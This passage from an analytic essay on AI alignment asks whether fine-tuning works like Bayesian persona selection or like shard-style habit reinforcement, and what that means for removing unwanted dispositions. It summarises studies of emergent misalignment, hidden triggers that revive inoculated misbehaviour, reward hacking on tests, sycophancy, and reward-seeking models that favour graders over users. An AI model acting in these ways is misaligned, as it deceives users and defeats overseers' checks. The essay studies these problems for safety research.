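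In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. This too produced some emergent misalignment, whereas training on popular tastes did not. They suggest that the model "perceives" malign intent in the answers anyway. That may be right, but few people would have guessed that such tastes are evidence of malice. Deleting evidence requires the likelihoods that the network actually uses, which may differ a lot from the ones a developer would write down.

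There is also some evidence about the prior. If post-training reweights existing personas, the model's state beforehand should help predict the result. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning. They could use these activations to predict how misaligned the answers to each question would be afterwards.

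### Deletion and contrary evidence with three hypotheses

Suppose training on bad code has made a model malicious, and the developer has to choose between deleting the code and adding examples of good behaviour. As with flattery, we need a third hypothesis to distinguish the two remedies. The numbers below are illustrative.

The prior probability is 0.98 that the Assistant is aligned, 0.01 that it is malicious everywhere, and 0.01 that it is malicious only when writing code. Training includes five episodes of bad code, each three times as probable under either malicious hypothesis as under the aligned one. These episodes multiply the weight of each malicious hypothesis by $3^5 = 243$ relative to the aligned one. The developer then either deletes them or adds five good chats. The chats contain no code, so they are equally probable under the aligned and code-only hypotheses, and each is three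 times as probable under those two as under malice everywhere.

| | Aligned | Malicious everywhere | Malicious only in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| After five episodes of bad code | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Bad code deleted | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Bad code kept, five good chats added | 0.29 | 0.003 | 0.71 |

A tester who only chats with the model would prefer the second remedy, because it reduces the probability of malice in chat to 0.3%, lower than before the bad code. But it reduces the probability of malice in code only from 83% to 71%, whereas deletion reduces it to 2%. Further chats can't bring the probability of malice in code below 71%, because they don't distinguish an aligned Assistant from one that is malicious only in code. Five good coding episodes, each counting 3 to 1 against both malicious hypotheses, would restore the prior exactly, but the developer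 would have to know to look at code.

Dubiński and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. Of these, 20% were for fish dishes that deliberately included a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but it gave some when they reworded the same questions to mention the sea, including 8.7% of replies to a user who was bored on a fishing trip.

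They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, which had nothing to do with programming. The rate rose to 25% when a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) told the model to write its answers as Python strings. With the same prompt and only 20% insecure code, the rate was 22.3%.

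In another experiment, the helpful conversations came after the insecure code. After 10,000 of them, misalignment was close to zero on standard questions and 0.41% with the Python prompt. The original GPT-4o, which deleting the insecure code should restore, scored 0% with that prompt. So some conditional misalignment survived, but the extra training removed much more of it than the three-hypothesis example would allow. Real conversations may also be evidence against malice in code. The order of training may matter too, although it would not change an exact posterior. In a rough comparison, the same kinds of data left far more misalignment when mixed together than when the good examples came last.

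### Inoculation prompting

A developer who knows about the bad code before training can also use inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training prompts asking for the unwanted behaviour. The developer trains on the original replies and leaves out the instruction when using the model. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, whereas praise for real bullying teaches the child to be a bully.

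In the formula for the posterior, this changes an episode's likelihood from $p(y \mid x, h)$ to $p(y \mid x', h)$, where $x'$ is the prompt with the added request. If a malicious Assistant writes the bad code 90% of the time and an aligned one 30% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 3, as in the example. If users ask for bad code and both Assistants then write it 90% of the time, the ratio is 1, and five episodes leave the prior unchanged.

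The probabilities are now the same as after deletion, but for a different reason. Deletion removes a likelihood from the product, and contrary evidence multiplies in another one. Inoculation keeps the episode in the data but changes what it is evidence for. The episode still shows what code looks like, and it is now evidence that the Assistant follows instructions. Inoculation doesn't help with a finished model unless the developer trains it again.

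If this account is right, a request that makes the behaviour more probable should inoculate better. In the example, a weaker request that raises the aligned Assistant's rate only to 60% leaves a ratio of 1.5. After five episodes, the total probability of malice is 13%, compared with 2% with the strong request and 83% with no request.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this prediction. They measured how strongly each instruction elicited the unwanted behaviour before training, and how well it inoculated when used in training. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, a pretrained Qwen model learned to cheat on programming problems by writing solutions that passed only the visible test. None of the instructions made it cheat before training, but they still reduced cheating when added to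 the training prompts. The account has trouble explaining this case, unless the instructions raised the probability of cheating by too little to show in the test. With two of the four instructions, the model solved more problems correctly than before training, although it had trained only on cheating solutions.

Tan and colleagues tested whether the meaning of the instruction matters. The system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, from another dataset of cheating and from the unpopular tastes. A prompt describing an assistant whose code often has subtle errors also worked for insecure code, but a placebo with very similar wording and no mention of errors did not. Prompts whose relevance depended on an invented fact worked only after the model had learned that fact. This fits the idea that background knowledge determines what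 an episode shows about a character.

Inoculation can be surprisingly specific. Wichers and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on arithmetic problems in which the user always proposed a correct answer and the model praised the user and agreed. The trained model then also agreed with wrong answers. Telling it during training that the user was correct reduced this false agreement. Telling it to praise the user made it praise users less after training, but mostly did not reduce the false agreement. The wording also mattered more than one would expect from a theory of characters. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

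Tan and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't involve characters. An instruction makes the reply less surprising, so training changes the model less in general. This explains their experiment with arithmetic answers written in Spanish and in capitals, which had nothing to do with the Assistant's morals. A model trained with the instruction to speak Spanish learned to use capitals but kept answering in English. For a Bayesian learner the two explanations are closely related, because data that the favoured hypothesis already predicts can't change its probability much. Most of the results therefore don't show whether the network has revised a belief about a persona or had less error to correct.

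### Triggers left by inoculation

Inoculated models sometimes misbehave again when the prompt contains certain words. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". GPT-4.1 models trained on the control dataset, which contains legitimate requests for insecure code, also gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when a question had educational framing like that used in training. GPT-4o models hardly ever did.

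In the most striking case, the training data contained 90 answers consistent with Hitler's biography among 3,000 ordinary examples. After training without inoculation, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler in 31% of replies to a question about its name, if the question used the special format of those 90 answers. Inoculating the model with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training brought this rate close to zero in most runs, but it was close to 100% when the instruction was present again. The rate was also substantial when the model was instructed never to adopt unexpected characters, although it varied a lot between runs.

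A Bayesian learner could acquire a trigger like this. Every inoculated episode supports the hypothesis that the Assistant misbehaves after a certain kind of instruction, and no episode shows it behaving well after one. The effect of the opposite instruction is harder to explain this way, because someone who understood that instruction would take it as a reason to expect normal behaviour. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) also reports that a boundary learned through an invented word depends more on the word than on its meaning in context, so negating the instruction often still triggers misbehaviour. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the strongest triggers were prompts that put the model into an internal state close to the one produced by the inoculation prompt. This similarity predicted a trigger's strength better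 than comparing the texts alone.

The placebo test suggests that an instruction's meaning matters when the developer chooses it, but the trained model's response to a new prompt depends heavily on how closely that prompt resembles the instruction. This dependence looks more like a habit tied to a context than reasoning about a character.

### Traits borrowed from characters in stories

If training is evidence about the Assistant, it should matter whether the Assistant appears in the data. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on stories whose characters were all human. One experiment trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person advises another. In 100 of them, the person asking for advice turns rude, and the adviser responds with subtly harmful suggestions. After this training, the Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite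 ones. After training on harmless stories alone, the rate with rude users was 0.9%.

A second experiment came closer to values in the sense of dispositions that guide choice. The stories showed people helping with spreadsheets or offering emotional support. Their advice was always good, and only their body language suggested which task they enjoyed. Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, then had to choose between the two kinds of task. It chose the spreadsheet task 66% of the time after stories about people who liked spreadsheets, 16% after stories about people who disliked them, and 43% after neutral stories. The preference also extended to tasks that appeared in no story. The model chose logic puzzles over recommending comforting films and books 61% of the time after the stories about people who liked spreadsheets, and 32% after the stories about people who disliked them.

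The Assistant picked up traits mainly from characters who resembled it. In some stories, helpful advisers began talking about bees when told not to do something, while dismissive advisers in other stories talked about crows. The researchers also swapped the topics in case one was easier to pick up. The Assistant adopted the helpful characters' quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' quirk in about 10%. A system prompt that made the Assistant dismissive reversed this preference. Quirks also transferred more often from advisers from prestigious universities such as Yale (49.6%) than from advisers from less prestigious ones (21.7%).

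*Story Imprinting* acknowledges that these results complicate the persona selection model. The stories are not direct evidence about who the Assistant is, and probably no character in the pretraining data talked about bees whenever told not to do something. The paper prefers to describe the effect as matching patterns between similar internal states.

A defender of the Bayesian description could reply that evidence about one person is often evidence about similar people. If helpful advisers tend to mention bees, and the Assistant is a helpful adviser, it is reasonable to infer that the Assistant will mention them too. The Bayesian description then still holds, but deletion is harder because the forget set would have to include stories that never mention an AI, each weighted by how closely its characters resemble the Assistant in the network's representation. In preliminary tests, stories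 about AIs did not transfer significantly more than stories about humans, so searching the data for AI characters would miss relevant evidence.

### New traits and agency outside the persona

Bayes' rule can only redistribute probability among hypotheses that already have some. If post-training creates a trait that no earlier character had, that trait has no prior to return to. Marks and colleagues accept that post-training teaches new abilities, such as the special syntax a model uses to call other software, but they describe this as the network learning that the Assistant knows the syntax. This description keeps the character central, but it uses "selection" loosely, since a character can apparently be given any new property.

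How much post-training adds to a pretrained model is an empirical question. According to Marks and colleagues, language models struggle to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes in post-training, which suggests that post-training mostly draws out existing abilities. But small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seem to have learned to solve them from scratch. In one comparison, fewer than 1% of a post-trained model's internal features were specific to it. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) suggests testing the persona selection model by asking how much of a post-trained model's behaviour can be understood by questioning the pretrained one.

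A bigger doubt is whether the persona accounts for everything a model does. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the network is a neutral simulator and every goal belongs to a character. At the other, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only when that serves them. In between, post-training might create a simple mechanism that chooses between characters. For example, a model rewarded for keeping users engaged might learn to estimate when the user is getting bored and then switch personalities. The system as a whole would pursue engagement, even if none of its personalities had that goal. Deleting evidence about the Assistant's character could leave such a mechanism in place.

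One of their experiments shows that the Assistant's preferences can affect text written in the user's voice. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to toss a coin, then ask for help with a harmless probability problem if it lands heads or with poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The message stopped just before the result. When asked to continue it as the user, the model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Over many such pairs of tasks, the pretrained version usually gave each result a probability near 50%. If the model were only predicting what a user would write, it should not favour the result that suits the Assistant.

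This is partly why Marks and colleagues think it too strong to equate fine-tuning with conditioning. One of several explanations they mention for the result is that the Assistant's traits leak into other characters. They also give two reasons for expecting personas to explain most behaviour. Post-training may add little that is fundamentally new, and reusing the ability to simulate characters is an easy way to fit data that consist almost entirely of dialogue. Both reasons could weaken as developers do more post-training. Their impression was that the model had not become a worse predictor during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they say they are unsure how complete the model is.

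### Tests of Bayesian updating

Even if personas explain everything, the network might not revise its estimate of them by Bayes' rule. One way to check is the martingale property, which requires a reasoner's expected future probability to equal the present one:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(h \mid d)\big] = p(h)$$

Suppose an observer assigns a 20% probability to the hypothesis that the Assistant flatters. A flatterer would praise the next draft with probability 60%, and a candid Assistant with probability 30%, so the overall probability of praise is 36%. Praise would raise the observer's estimate to 33%, and criticism would lower it to 12.5%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two results average 20%. If the observer could predict that the response to the next draft would raise the estimate on average, the estimate should already be higher.

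Language models do not pass this test reliably. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that they violate the property in controlled experiments with simple statistical data. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses the test to measure entrenchment, or how well a model's starting opinion predicts which way that opinion will move after further reasoning. A related requirement is that the order of independent examples should not matter. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) argues that failures of this kind rule out exact Bayesian prediction, although a model's predictions can still be close to Bayesian ones on average. That would be compatible with the good fit that Bigelow and colleagues found for personas described in prompts.

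Correlational evidence also suggests that models compare personas in a Bayesian way. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B write one-sentence news summaries as 22 characters, then asked it, in various roles, whether it had written each one. As the plain Assistant, it said it had written 89% of the librarian's summaries but 5% of the pirate's. When it played a distinctive role such as a pirate or a dragon, the best predictor of its answers was how much lower its uncertainty about the text was in that role than as the Assistant. G. interprets this as an implicit likelihood-ratio test, with the Assistant as the standard alternative, but does not identify the circuits that would carry it out.

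All these tests concern how a finished model responds to text in its prompt, whereas the subtraction model assumes that training is a Bayesian update of the weights. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that small transformers, the type of network behind language models, can match exact Bayesian predictions in controlled tasks even if their training is not such an update.

The most direct evidence here is discouraging for that claim. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (*Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, 2026) inserted short first-person reflections, written to follow a set of ethical principles, into about 10% of the documents used to pretrain a 3-billion-parameter model. One version received the reflections throughout pretraining, and another only in its final stage. Both versions learned from the same set of words and then had identical post-training, so they would have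 ended up alike if training had computed an exact posterior.

The versions with early and late reflections ended up with different values. In moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data, the early version gave most weight to truthfulness and justice, while the late version, like the models without any reflections, favoured learning and creativity. The early version also did 19 percentage points better at avoiding risky choices, though this advantage was only about 4 points in a smaller model trained on less data. But late reflections were at least as good for resisting attempts to trick the model into harmful answers.

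The results of this experiment fit the persona selection model fairly well. The benefits depended on post-training that matched the persona from pretraining, as expected if post-training attaches the Assistant to a character the network had already learned. But that character depended on when the evidence appeared in training. A developer who wanted to delete the reflections would therefore need a different correction for each version of the network, even though the text to be deleted is the same.

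## Values as reinforced, context-dependent habits

Shard theory describes values as habits built by training. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it in 2022 to explain human values. David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory*, presents it as a research programme on how reinforcement schedules shape learned values, in people and in AI systems. The timing of evidence shouldn't matter if training revises a belief, but timing should matter a great deal if training builds habits, because an early habit affects what a person does next and so which other habits they form.

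### From a reward to a shard

CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Berkeley research centre where Turner worked, describes someone who visits a friend and tells a joke. The friend smiles, which activates the visitor's reward centre. The brain then performs credit assignment, strengthening the thoughts that led to the reward, such as "visit my friend" and "tell a joke", so that they come more readily in similar situations. After many such events the visitor has a friendship shard, a learned computation that steers behaviour when certain contexts activate it, perhaps a free evening.

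In a language model, the simplest version of this process is the REINFORCE algorithm. After the model gives reply $a$ to prompt $x$ and receives reward $r$, the algorithm changes the weights $\theta$ to

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta\, r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)$ is the direction that makes the reply more probable, and the reward sets how far to move in it. Weights that have no influence on the reply's probability stay as they were.

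Suppose a nervous novice writer submits a weak story, the model praises it, and the writer gives a thumbs-up. Training on that rating strengthens whatever produced the praise, perhaps one computation that recognises nervous authors and another that generates compliments. If a request to debug a program activates neither computation, the model can learn to flatter novice writers without learning to flatter programmers.

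Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, recommends the more general term "cognitive pattern" for computations that influence a model's actions. One example, which goes back to Turner, makes an agent grab any trash that appears near the centre of its visual field. A reflex like this hardly counts as a value, because it doesn't favour any outcome. On Pope and Turner's account, shards become more like values as the agent learns to predict consequences. A shard can then favour a plan because the plan leads to a clean room.

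### Why the reward has no likelihood

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that reinforcement learning usually doesn't teach an agent to want reward, though people often assume it does. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. If the task is eating pizza, a reward optimiser would skip the pizza as long as the reward arrived anyway. Turner expects training to produce agents that want pizza, or that just have pizza-eating habits, because reward strengthens the computations that were active when it arrived. On this view, reward shapes how the agent thinks but doesn't specify what it should value.

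This leaves the first step of the subtraction model without an input. Likelihoods can favour one hypothesis over another only if the two predict different observations. REINFORCE uses the reward only as a multiplier and doesn't compare it with what any hypothesis about the good would have predicted. Many algorithms first subtract an average reward, so that unexpected rewards have the largest effect, but that average predicts how much reward the model will get, not what is worth wanting.

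The model sampled the reply from its own probabilities, which makes it hard for a defender to treat the reply as the data. A reasoner who knew it had produced a reply this way would learn nothing from it about how it ought to answer, just as nobody should become surer of an opinion because they heard themselves express it. With $r = 1$, the formula is a step of supervised fine-tuning on the model's own reply, whereas fine-tuning on someone else's replies can at least resemble learning about a character. The reward-as-likelihood formula doesn't help, because it describes the optimum of training with a KL penalty and not the individual steps towards it.

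### Pólya's urn

A shard influences its own later reinforcement. The person with a friendship shard accepts more invitations, sees more smiles and so gives the shard more chances to grow. A model that praises most drafts gets most of its ratings for praise, and if it never writes a candid review, no user can reward it for one. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues more generally that exploration determines which behaviours and motivations the reward function evaluates. Skill adds to the effect. Puria (2026) writes in *Puria's Shortform* that a highly rewarded behaviour becomes more skilled and also strengthens the motivation behind it at the expense of others.

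The simplest model of this feedback is George Pólya's urn, which starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. If red stands for flattery and blue for candour, each draw makes the same behaviour more likely next time.

Suppose the first draw is red. The urn now holds two red balls and one blue, and the expected share of red stays at two thirds. After 100 draws, the expected count is 68 red balls out of 102. If a developer then removes one red ball to undo the first draw, the expected count is 67 out of 101, or about 66%, whereas the expected share without that draw would have been 50%.

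The same numbers can describe a belief. If someone with a flat prior about a coin's bias, Beta(1, 1), sees 67 heads in 100 tosses, their posterior is Beta(68, 34), with a mean of 68/102. Deleting one head gives Beta(67, 34), which is exactly the posterior of someone who never saw that toss.

| | Belief about a coin | Share of red in the urn |
|---|---|---|
| After 100 draws | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| After removing one red draw | 66.3% | 66.3% |
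| If the first draw had never happened | 66.3% | 50% |

Subtraction gives the right answer for the coin because the other 99 tosses would have come out the same whether or not anyone saw the first one, whereas in the urn the first draw helped cause the later ones.

Pólya's urn produces sequences of colours with the same probabilities as tosses of a coin whose bias is picked at random between 0 and 1, so no statistical test on the sequence could tell the two cases apart. The urn's expected future share of red always equals its present share, which is the martingale property, and the order of the colours doesn't affect a sequence's probability. A learner could therefore pass both of these tests of Bayesian updating even if deletion gives the wrong counterfactual for it.

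The size of the error from subtraction depends on when the draw took place. Removing the ball added by the hundredth draw restores the urn to exactly its state before that draw. Drawing red when the urn holds 50 balls of each colour raises the expected final share of red by only half a percentage point, compared with 17 points for the first draw.

The first draw can be removed exactly if every new ball carries a label naming the ball whose draw produced it. After the first draw the urn holds three balls, and each will account for 34 of the final 102 on average, counting itself and its descendants. Taking out the red ball added by the first draw, along with all its descendants, leaves an expected 34 red and 34 blue. The remaining balls behave like a shorter run of an urn that never had the first draw. For a language model, the corresponding record would need more than the prompts, replies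 and rewards. It would have to show which replies the model would not have written without a given update.

### Runs that start the same and end differently

The urn reinforces whichever colour is drawn, whereas a developer can reward candour and not flattery. Strong enough rewards will correct an early chance imbalance if the model keeps sampling both kinds of reply, but nothing corrects it when the two earn equal rewards. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses a simple model of reinforcement learning to study the effects of the starting point, one of which it calls "rich-get-richer dynamics".

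The effect already appears in the three-reply example, where honesty started at 50% and flattery at 30%. Suppose training uses only the helpfulness reward, which is 1 for both of these and 0 for refusal. If the model stores one score (a logit) per reply and follows the exact gradient of the expected reward, each step changes the score of reply $a$ by

$$\Delta \ell(a) = \eta\,\pi(a)\,\big[r(a) - \bar r\,\big]$$

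where $\bar r$ is the average reward. The factor $\pi(a)$ gives a bigger increase to whichever rewarded reply is already more common. By the time refusals have fallen to 1%, honesty is at about 78% and flattery at 21%. With enough further training, flattery disappears. If the starting figures for honesty and flattery had been the other way round, honesty would have disappeared instead. The Bayesian formula would have kept the odds between them at 5 to 3 throughout.

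An experiment with a real model shows how far training runs can diverge. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B on 2,400 prompts, mostly about the model itself, and after each answer asked it to choose its own reward from 0 to 9. There were 60 runs, 30 with each of two wordings of that request. All started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order. The resulting models had quite different characters. One professed loyalty to a political party, one claimed to love the universe and one wrote hyphenated nonsense. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, but afterwards some versions gave other identities, including Llama-3 and the Guardian Angel of China.

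Zhong calls this a toy project, and letting a model set its own reward makes the feedback unusually direct. Still, within each half of the experiment, the prompts could not explain why the model became a party loyalist in one run and not in another. The runs differed in what the models happened to write and how they then rated it, so a forget set made up of prompts would be identical for every run.

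Self-generated data can also carry a trait without any reward. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) passed a trait down three lineages of models. The first model learned it from text about owls, and later generations trained only on numbers. Pooled over the lineages, 56% of replies expressed the trait in the first generation trained on numbers, and 21% still did in the tenth. The original model, without this training, expressed it in none of 300 replies. The trait weakened, unlike the share of red in the urn, but a tenth-generation model never trained on the owl text, so deleting that text would remove none of its training data. A measure of the trait inside the network fell less than its expression did, and at the tenth generation was still 47% to 58% of the first model's level, depending on the layer.

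### Extinction in animals

Psychologists have long known that a habit can survive after the behavior stops. In a typical experiment, a rat hears a tone before each of several shocks and learns to freeze at the tone. The experimenter then plays the tone without shocks until the rat stops freezing, a procedure called extinction.

An influential 1972 model by Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner treats extinction as real removal. In its simplest form, the strength $V$ of the association changes on each trial by

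$$\Delta V = \alpha(\lambda - V)$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 if a shock follows the tone and 0 if none does. With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.3, ten pairings raise $V$ from 0 to 0.97, and ten tones without a shock bring it back to 0.03. By then the rat should be almost indistinguishable from one that never had a shock.

In real rats, freezing at the tone often returns after extinction, either after a few weeks without any trials or after a single shock without the tone. It also returns if extinction took place in a different box and the experimenter moves the rat back to the first one, an effect psychologists call renewal. Extinction seems to teach the rat something new and leave much of the old association between tone and shock in place.

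Samuel Gershman, David Blei and Yael Niv gave a Bayesian explanation in 2010. In their model, the animal assumes that hidden causes produce what it observes, and it groups trials by their probable cause. The prior probability that a trial comes from a known cause is proportional to the number of earlier trials assigned to that cause, and a new cause gets a fixed weight. This generalises Pólya's urn, except that the model's counts express a belief about the world and do not produce the next trial.

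Suppose a rat has had ten shocks after the tone in box A and assigned them all to one cause, and that the weight for a new cause is 1. Before the next trial, the rat gives a new cause a probability of 1/11. The tone then sounds without a shock. Counting only the box and the missing shock, and giving each cause flat priors about both, the probability of a new cause rises to 25% if the rat is still in box A. It rises to 78% in box B, because both the box and the outcome have changed. If the rat does infer a new cause, it treats the trials without a shock as evidence about that cause, and its beliefs about the old one don't change. When the rat returns to box A, the old cause becomes more likely than the new one and the fear returns.

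In this model, extinction adds contrary evidence without ruling out the hypothesis behind the fear, much as good chats didn't rule out the hypothesis of malice in code. So a disposition that returns after it seemed to be gone doesn't prove that the learner isn't Bayesian. If the ten pairings were deleted from the rat's posterior, there would be no fear to return. The deletion would also correctly show what the rat would have learned without them, because the experimenter chose the trials and would have run the later ones anyway.

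Very young rats and rats with early damage to the hippocampus do not show renewal. Gershman and colleagues suggest that these animals have a limited capacity to infer new causes, so extinction has to change the old association. If the analogy holds for networks, the same corrective training could overwrite a disposition in one model and merely hide it in another, depending on how readily each model distinguishes contexts.

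### Subtracting the cheese vector

In 2023, Turner, Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer and other colleagues looked for something like shards inside a small network. Other researchers had trained it to move a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese, which was always in the top-right corner region. When the cheese was placed elsewhere after training, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top right. It was more likely to choose the cheese when the cheese was close. Turner and colleagues took this to mean that the network had several goals, each with more influence in some contexts than in others.

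They then ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and took the difference between its internal activations at one layer. Subtracting this "cheese vector" as the network ran made the mouse largely ignore the cheese and head for the top right, much as it would in a maze without cheese. The researchers also found eleven channels that tracked where the cheese was, and they could partly steer the mouse to other squares by editing those channels.

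This subtraction is very different from deleting evidence. Training rewarded only reaching the cheese, so if the network had been retrained without that reward, nothing would have trained it to solve mazes or to prefer the top right. Subtracting the vector removed the pursuit of cheese but kept the other skills and habits that the same rewards had built. The result isn't retrain equivalence, though it may well be more useful to a developer.

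It is also unclear whether subtracting the vector removed a value, because the mouse might have stopped seeing the cheese rather than stopped wanting it. Adding the vector did not noticeably increase cheese-seeking, and a vector from one maze worked in another mainly when the cheese was in a similar place. Both findings fit better with the mouse not seeing the cheese. Subtracting the vector also left the weights unchanged, so the mouse pursued cheese again as soon as the researchers stopped.

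### Traits that spread without a reward

Shard theory describes how one reinforced computation grows, but developers usually measure how common a trait is across a model's replies. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, borrow an equation for this from evolutionary biology. Let $s(x,a)$ score how much of the trait a reply shows, and let $\omega_t$ be the factor by which training step $t$ multiplies the probability of that prompt and reply. If the score of a given reply doesn't change, the average level of the trait changes by

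$$\Delta T_t = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega_t, s)$$

This is the Price equation without its second term, which covers traits whose scores change during the step. A trait spreads if training tends to make the replies that show it more probable, whatever the reason. Soubki and colleagues call a trait that spreads without being a target of the reward a hitchhiker. In the three-reply example, the helpfulness reward alone raised flattery from 30% to 34%, and $\mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$ equals that 4-point increase.

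To test the equation on a language model, they trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint from the user. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They varied how often the hints were right, then measured sycophancy by whether changing a wrong hint changed the model's answer. When the training hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, wrong hints had almost no effect by the end of training. At 50%, one of three runs learned to follow nearly every wrong hint, and at 75% and 90%, two of three did. A control model trained without hints answered 99% of the questions correctly, so the network could easily learn the task.

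This result also has a Bayesian reading. The models picked up the habit only when the hints were right more than 25% of the time, the accuracy of guessing among four options. They may have learned, correctly, that the person giving hints was worth listening to, which would be a factual belief rather than a taste for agreement. But this reading does not easily explain why runs with equally reliable hints ended at opposite extremes.

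A developer who wants to subtract the sycophancy has no sycophancy reward to divide out, because the rewards that caused it were for correct answers. Soubki and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for sycophancy to the reward, which in Bayesian terms would be contrary evidence.

They also followed 15 internal features of a larger Qwen model during training on arithmetic word problems. The Price equation predicted the changes from step to step with a correlation of 0.98. The equation is true by definition for any process that reweights a population, so the experiment mainly confirms that researchers can estimate its terms from samples. Bayesian updating also reweights a population, with $p(d \mid h)/p(d)$ in place of $\omega_t$, so a good fit can't show whether a trait spread because of evidence or because of reinforcement.

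Removing a step from reinforcement learning differs from removing a piece of evidence. After $n$ steps, the probability of each prompt and reply is its starting value times $\omega_0\,\omega_1 \cdots \omega_{n-1}$. If the factors came from independent pieces of evidence, dividing out $\omega_5$ would leave the others correct. In reinforcement learning, a model that had skipped that step would have written different replies and earned different rewards afterwards, so the later factors would have changed too. Working out what that model would have become requires a forecast, and Soubki and colleagues describe their equation as a way to account for past changes, not to forecast training.

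Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, focuses more on causes. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments.

### Objections to shard theory

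One such strategy is to work out what will earn reward and do that. Turner's essay argued that agents would usually not learn this strategy. But it can be reinforced in every kind of task, while a task-specific habit is reinforced only in its own. *Physics of RL* studies this with a toy model and finds that reward-seeking can become dominant even if it starts out very improbable, as long as training is varied enough.

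The evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an experiment on versions of o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning. They trained each version further to believe that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

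Turner can accept some of this. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE, which excludes systems that plan by searching for high predicted reward. His definition is also hard to meet, because a model that cheats to make a test pass may be pursuing a passing test rather than the reward. But the o3 result is hard to describe as a habitual response to familiar contexts, since the models acted on newly learned beliefs about what the grader would reward.

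ErisApprentice (2024) raises a related objection about people in an essay also called *Shard Theory*. They find that shard theory's emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning, but that the theory neglects top-down influences, which may make learned values less local. Someone who reads an argument against eating meat may change what they order in every restaurant at once, even though no reward has followed a vegetarian meal in any of them. If the argument turns out to rest on a false claim, they also have a reason to change back.

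Shard theory can accommodate such cases by positing shards that respond to arguments, but this makes it harder to say what the theory rules out. A shard could be a reflex, a goal or a whole persona, and nobody has a standard way to count the shards in a large model. Betley defends talk of cognitive patterns on practical grounds, arguing that this vocabulary may match how training works and so lead to better alignment research. That is a reasonable case for using the vocabulary, but it doesn't settle which of a model's dispositions are habits.

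Removing evidence could change one part of a disposition and leave another intact. Suppose a model flatters its grader because it has learned to seek reward and believes that the grader likes flattery. Removing the evidence for that belief would stop the flattery, but the model would still look for whatever the grader does like.

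## Removing a disposition in practice

A developer who wants to stop a model from flattering people can usually find some examples of flattery in the training data, but seldom all of them. The developer might want to remove only the influence of those examples, or might want to remove flattery in general and use the examples to identify it. These aims can require very different changes to the model.

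### Untraining and behaviour removal

Triantafillou and colleagues define each aim by the retrained model that the result should match. Let $D$ be the training data, $S$ the forget set, and $\mathcal{A}(D)$ the model that training on $D$ produces. (Training is partly random, so strictly this is a distribution over models.) Untraining should produce a model indistinguishable from

$$\mathcal{A}(D \setminus S)$$

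where $D \setminus S$ means the training data without the forget set. Behaviour removal involves a larger set, $S^{\text{full}}$, which contains every training example of the behaviour. The result should be indistinguishable from

$$\mathcal{A}(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$$

but the developer supplies only $S$, so the method has to generalise from those examples to the rest.

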